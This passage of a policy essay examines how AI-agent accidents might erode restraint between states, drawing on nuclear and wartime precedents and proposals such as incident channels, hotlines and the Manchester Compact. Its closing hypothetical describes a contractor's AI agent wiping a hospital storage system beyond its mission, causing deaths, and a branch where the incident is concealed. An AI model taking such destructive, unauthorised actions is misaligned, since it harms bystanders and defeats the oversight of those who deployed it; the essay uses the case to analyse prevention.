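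An obvious objection is that none of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and officers had to assess and dismiss each one. They had hours to decide, established channels to Moscow, and a shared understanding of where the nuclear limits lay. AI could shorten the time to decide and confuse the information, though Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that it could also improve early warning.

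This reply explains why past luck may not last, but it concerns war between great powers more than the spread of precedents. The evidence on precedents from the Second World War is mixed. Japan used gas in China for years, but Britain and Germany did not use it on each other. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939, yet the Anglo-German understanding on cities held until the following May. A great power may learn from a small war that a weapon works, but it still has to consider whether its rival can hit back. The claim that precedents spread is more convincing for new AI weapons, for which governments have agreed on so few rules, than it would have been for gas.

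The strongest evidence against the premise that restraint only erodes comes from accidents that led to new rules. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion, code-named Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, soon called for a halt to testing, and protests spread around the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests in late 1958. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

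Restraint on nuclear testing recovered slowly and incompletely. The Soviet Union ended the testing moratorium in 1961, and governments carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came nine years after Castle Bravo but only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, so concern about fallout can't fully explain it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could also keep testing underground, which made the ban much easier for them to accept. Still, the treaty did restore some restraint, and it has lasted.

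Accidents may be more likely to produce rules when both sides can imagine suffering, or causing, the next one. Castle Bravo frightened people around the world, including in the United States, which was responsible, and the Cuban crisis frightened both leaders. The stray bombs on London in 1940 hurt one side and gave it a grievance against the other. Jaslo is a partial exception, because the limit on gas survived even though the gas there hurt only Germans. But the Germans had their own reasons to fear a gas war.

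The accidents of 2026 resemble Castle Bravo more than London in this respect. Other companies could easily imagine themselves in OpenAI's position. If an agent damaged a rival country's hospitals, that would be much closer to London.

### Is there nothing to stop it?

Several safeguards exist or are on the way, so this premise is false as stated. But agreements with independent verification, the most reliable kind of safeguard, have become rare. Wan and colleagues count 17 new ones in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The remedies now under discussion for AI are weaker, and each would interrupt the spiral at a different point.

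*Incident notification* would make an accident easier to recognize, because the responsible government would warn its rival before the rival drew its own conclusions. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The American announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents".

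There has been little visible progress since then. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries planned to establish, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust, rivalry and accusations of AI theft as obstacles.

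A notification also has to be early and believable. OpenAI took about eight days to notice the main attack on Hugging Face, and it would then have had to tell the US government before the government could tell anyone else. Being believed is harder still, because a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same apology. A notification is more convincing if the government sending it also makes a sacrifice, such as handing over the agent's full records or helping with repairs.

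*Hotlines* give a government an alternative to immediate retaliation. Unlike one-way notification, a hotline lets the victim ask questions. Shugart warns that China has tended to treat such links as a reward for good American behavior. If that continues, China may stop answering when relations are worst. The 1963 hotline worked partly because Washington and Moscow both expected to use it in a crisis.

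An *autonomous incidents agreement* would prevent some accidents and make others easier to interpret. Horowitz and Scharre proposed one in 2021, modeled on the Incidents at Sea agreement and the old prize rules for warships. Governments would agree on how their drones should behave near each other, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and consult when something went wrong. They might also mark their drones to show how autonomous each one is, or keep them out of some areas. The main advantage is that a rival could check compliance by watching what the drones do, since it cannot inspect their software.

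Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could declare that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every country did this, no ship would start a fight on purpose. But two such ships would play tit-for-tat at machine speed. If a faulty sensor reported a shot that never happened, the ships would keep firing at each other until a human intervened or one of them sank. The rule would be safer if it sometimes required a ship to withdraw and report instead of firing back.

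Existing agreements do not cover most of this. Shugart finds that the 2014 American and Chinese rules for encounters at sea and in the air appear to leave out uncrewed warships. He suggests adding a signal that a drone's owner no longer controls it, but cautions that exercises suggest such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. Such measures would be harder to apply to agents in computer networks, which cannot be marked with paint or lights, and a government running a secret operation would not want its agent to identify itself.

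*Simple thresholds* would give both sides a line to return to after a breach. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly border clashes in 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre report that both armies generally avoided firearms, as agreements of 1996 and 2005 required. Using firearms differs in kind from other ways of fighting, so soldiers could keep to the ban even while they were killing each other. A comparable line for AI would be "no agents in hospital networks" rather than "adequate human oversight," which each side could define differently.

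Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the *Manchester Compact*, for its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

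Independent checks would probably help most with competitive matching, because a company that could verify its competitors' safeguards would have less reason to lower its own out of suspicion. Quick reporting would help with misread accidents. But the plan's aims are general, and none forbids a particular act that a rival could easily recognize. The plan also depends on countries Britain cannot direct. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs support from the United States and China.

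Other governments could go ahead without them. Wan and colleagues recommend the approach that produced the treaty against cluster munitions, in which willing states set a deadline and no country had a veto. The treaty gained 111 signatories, though not the United States, Russia or China. Wan and colleagues believe it has made using cluster munitions more damaging to a country's reputation, but Russia and Ukraine have both used them openly. An AI treaty made this way would also leave out the rivals most likely to retaliate against each other.

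### Company safeguards and state attacks

The argument from accidents and retaliation mostly fails for company safeguards, where ordinary competition is the greater threat. But governments can impose the same rule on every company. Scharre compares this with financial markets, where fast automated trading can cause sudden crashes. Regulators there require "circuit breakers", which pause all trading when prices move too quickly. A regulator could likewise order every company to pause a dangerous kind of test, so that none lost ground by stopping, but no such authority exists over the United States and China.

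The argument is more convincing for attacks between governments. A damaged hospital or power station creates a real grievance, the victim can retaliate, and neither side can take the other to a court that both must obey. But governments have usually been cautious about cyberattacks, at least outside wars, and this still counts against the argument.

Weaker company safeguards could still undermine restraint between governments, because governments and their contractors get their agents largely from the same companies. If poorer testing made those agents err more often, restraint between governments that copied each other would break down sooner, as cooperation does between tit-for-tat players who make more mistakes. Competition between companies would have caused the earlier breakdown, even if no company had retaliated against another.

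### One accident, followed twice

Suppose country A approves a contractor's plan to break up a criminal gang in country B, much as the American program of August 2026 allows. The contractor's AI agent has permission to enter the gang's servers, copy its files and disable its equipment. The gang has hidden its files on a computing company's storage system, which also holds the records of 14 hospitals. The agent finds the gang's files, wrongly concludes that the whole system belongs to the gang, and wipes it. The hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away, and two patients die on the longer journeys.

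Investigators in country B see a skilled intruder that came through servers in three other countries and erased medical data. They do not yet know that a gang was using the same system.

In the version with absorption, the contractor notices on Monday morning that the agent has erased far more than it should have. The contractor stops the agent and informs the officials who approved the operation. By evening, A's government has admitted responsibility through an incident channel. It hands over the agent's records and a copy of the hospital data that the agent had made before the wipe. B's investigators compare these with their own evidence and find that the agent had been searching for the gang's files and had left a neighboring medical system alone.

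B's government still faces public anger, so it protests, expels several diplomats and demands compensation, but it does not attack. A pays and suspends the contractor. The hospitals are running normally by Friday. Months later, the two governments agree that companies holding medical records are off limits, a clearer rule than they had before.

To reach this outcome, A has admitted entering B's networks, exposed its methods, and accepted blame for two deaths. B also takes a risk, because A might have invented the story about the gang to hide a test of B's hospital defenses. The matching evidence makes that unlikely, but B cannot rule it out.

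In the version without absorption, the contractor says nothing because it fears losing its contract. On Tuesday, A's government denies any involvement and believes its denial, as Germany's did after the *Athenia* was sunk. It learns the truth on Thursday, but its lawyers advise silence. Two weeks later, B traces the intrusion to the contractor. Since A approved the contractor's work and then denied everything, B concludes that A attacked its hospitals on purpose.

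B's leaders choose what they consider an equal response and shut down appointments at one of A's hospital groups for a day. Their own agent gets into a shared supplier, and the shutdown spreads to 40 hospitals. A's leaders know their first act was an accident, so they see B's as the first deliberate attack on hospitals, and a bigger one. They respond by disabling the computers of B's health ministry. Afterward both governments change their agents' orders. Agents previously had to stay out of medical networks, but now they may enter one if an enemy system is connected to it.

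This second version could also stop early. B might decide that publishing its evidence would hurt A more than an attack, or it might worry about its remaining hospitals. If B already had a plan to disrupt A's hospitals that month, the accident would have been little more than an occasion to carry it out. The agent makes the same mistake in both versions, and the two governments begin with the same intentions. The versions first differ on Monday morning, when the contractor decides whether to report what its agent has done.
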